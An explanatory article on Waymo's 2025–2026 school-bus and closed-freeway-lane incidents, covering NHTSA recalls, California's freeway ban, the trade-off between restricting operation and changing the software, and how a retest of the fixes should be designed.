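On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

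This would have looked to a child at the kerb like the incidents of the previous autumn, but the cause was different. In the autumn the software overrode a correct decision to stop, while in January a person gave it a false answer. Correcting the car's priorities could therefore fix the first problem without fixing the second.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 of the vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a recall query is not a finding that the fix failed. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

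"Most" is hard to interpret without that total, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, but by November 2026 the fix had been in use for about 36 school weeks. Suppose there were 18 incidents before the fix and 27 after it. Then 60% came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 2 to 0.75. The fix could have removed most of the problem, although any school bus incident after a completed repair needs an explanation.

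Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, particularly if it extends to Austin, where the bus in the January incident had cameras that record drivers who pass its stop arms. But a citation requires somebody to record the incident and act on it, so there may have been incidents that weren't cited. Some earlier incidents were serious. In one of the 19 violations that Austin's school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

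### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also kept entering freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The table shows the known cases in 2026 and how the company responded to each group.

| Date | Known entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to closures |
| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area, between cones | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software from 16 June |
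| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Made another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide, after California had banned them |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two reasons why its cars entered freeway construction zones in the spring. In some cases the cars failed to recognise the construction zone. In others they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might move between the cones to get away from something in its own lane. In the second group, as in the school bus fault, a rule that is sensible by itself overrode a more important one.

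The June update addressed both reasons. It helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

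The first of the eight entries into closed lanes came in October, more than three months after the June update. After these entries, Waymo made a change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones. If there were no entries between July and September, the June update would have looked successful all summer. The reason the entries resumed is unclear. Crews may have begun to set out closures differently, the cars may have met more of them, or a later software change may have undone part of the repair.

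California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their operation there an "imminent hazard" to the public because they kept driving into zones with workers and equipment. The ban covers driverless testing as well as the commercial service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It filed the new recall, 26E086, on 19 November and was still working on the final remedy as of 30 November.

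Waymo has called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The company attributes the entries to unusual circumstances, describes recalls as a standard part of refining its technology, and points out that none of the 11 entries in October and November led to a collision or an injury. That record offers limited reassurance, because even if those entries were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible with a collision in nearly one entry out of four. It is also hard to call 24 entries in seven months isolated, although nobody outside Waymo can say how often the cars made the mistake without knowing how many closures they passed correctly.

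### What a retest should contain

A team should begin a retest by trying to reproduce the original failure with the old software. If the old software passes, the test hasn't reproduced the fault, so a pass by the new software doesn't show that the fault is fixed. This could easily have happened with the school buses, because a parked bus on a test track might not have triggered the fault if the false prediction depended on how the bus or the traffic behind it was moving.

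The team should then test variations of the failure. The cars in Phoenix missed signs at closed ramps, while the cars in the Bay Area entered a closed lane by driving between cones from the open lane next to it. A team that retested only the ramps could have concluded in early May that the problem was solved. Moving the signs would not have revealed the Bay Area problem either, so the team has to ask how else a car could end up in the same dangerous place.

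Both histories are also reasons to test what happens when two rules conflict. If the software has 20 rules for when the car should stop, move or change lanes, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. In many pairs, the two rules can't apply at the same time, and a small team could review the whole list in a few days. For each pair that can conflict, the team has to decide which rule should take priority and then stage the conflict. For example, an ambulance may come up behind a car that has stopped for a school bus. The car should probably make room if it can without passing the bus, and otherwise stay where it is.

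| Part of the retest | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | The car stops for a bus, then predicts that it is in the way | The car reaches a signed ramp closure, or cones beside its lane |
| Close variants | The bus is ahead or oncoming; other drivers pass it; a van hides the stop arm | A truck hides the sign; the cones are further apart; the car is already inside the zone |
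| Conflicting rules | An ambulance comes up behind the car | A stalled vehicle blocks the only open lane |
| Wrong or late help | The employee says the bus has no active signals | The employee can't tell which lane is closed |
| Behaviour to preserve | The car still makes room for a city bus | The car still follows an officer's directions through the cones |

The wrong answer in Austin shows why a retest should include remote staff. Testers can give the car false answers and see which ones make it drive dangerously. One remedy would be to ask a second employee whenever the first answer would send the car past a possible school bus. If each employee is wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. Asking a second employee also takes more staff time, and there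 was already too little of it during the power cut.

The last row of the table is there because a repair can break something that used to work. The school bus fault came from an update to a different part of the software. Someone testing only the new predictions might have found them more accurate than the old ones and approved the release. A company therefore needs to keep its tests for old failures and run them on every new version, including versions whose changes seem unrelated to buses or construction zones.

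### Restricting operation or changing the software

A restriction works quickly and doesn't require the company to understand the fault. Driverless cars that are barred from freeways don't have to recognise a closed freeway lane. The company still has to check that the cars obey, since a Waymo had already strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025. But checking a car's route against a map is much easier than checking its response to every arrangement of cones.

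Narrower restrictions preserve more of the service but require better information. Keeping cars away from planned closures leaves most freeways open, but it doesn't help with closures missing from the list. The weather limits and map changes that followed the San Antonio flood have the same weakness, because they depend on someone predicting where the water will be.

A restriction can also move the danger elsewhere. Cars kept off freeways make the same trips on city streets, where they meet more junctions and pedestrians. Keeping them off freeways may still be the right choice while they keep entering active work zones, but a company should compare the two risks before it assumes a restriction is safe.

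After the school bus incidents, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating when students usually travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, NHTSA's director of defects investigation, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to, and whether it had developed a software fix. According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, a copy of a news report, the district said Waymo had refused to halt operations around schools. If the restriction covered four hours a day on 180 school days, it would remove 720 hours of service a year, or about 8%. Waymo would probably lose more than 8% of its business, because many people also need a taxi at those times. But the restriction would probably have prevented the January incident, which happened at 7:55 in the morning and was caused by a human error that the November fix did not address.

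A software change can work in places and at times that no restriction covers, and it keeps the service running, but the company has to find the right cause and show that the change works. When people could be badly hurt and the cause is uncertain, it makes sense to restrict operation first, change the software, and then lift the restriction in stages. Waymo restricted freeway driving in both April and May, but it was difficult to judge when the cars were ready to return.

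Before it reopens the freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene before a car enters a closed lane. By the 3/*n* rule, the test cars would have to pass 3,000 closures without trying to enter one to show, with 95% confidence, that they try to enter fewer than one in 1,000. At 50 closures a night, that would take 60 nights. The closures would also have to vary in their signs, cones and lighting, because passing the same roadworks every night would show very little about how the cars would handle others.
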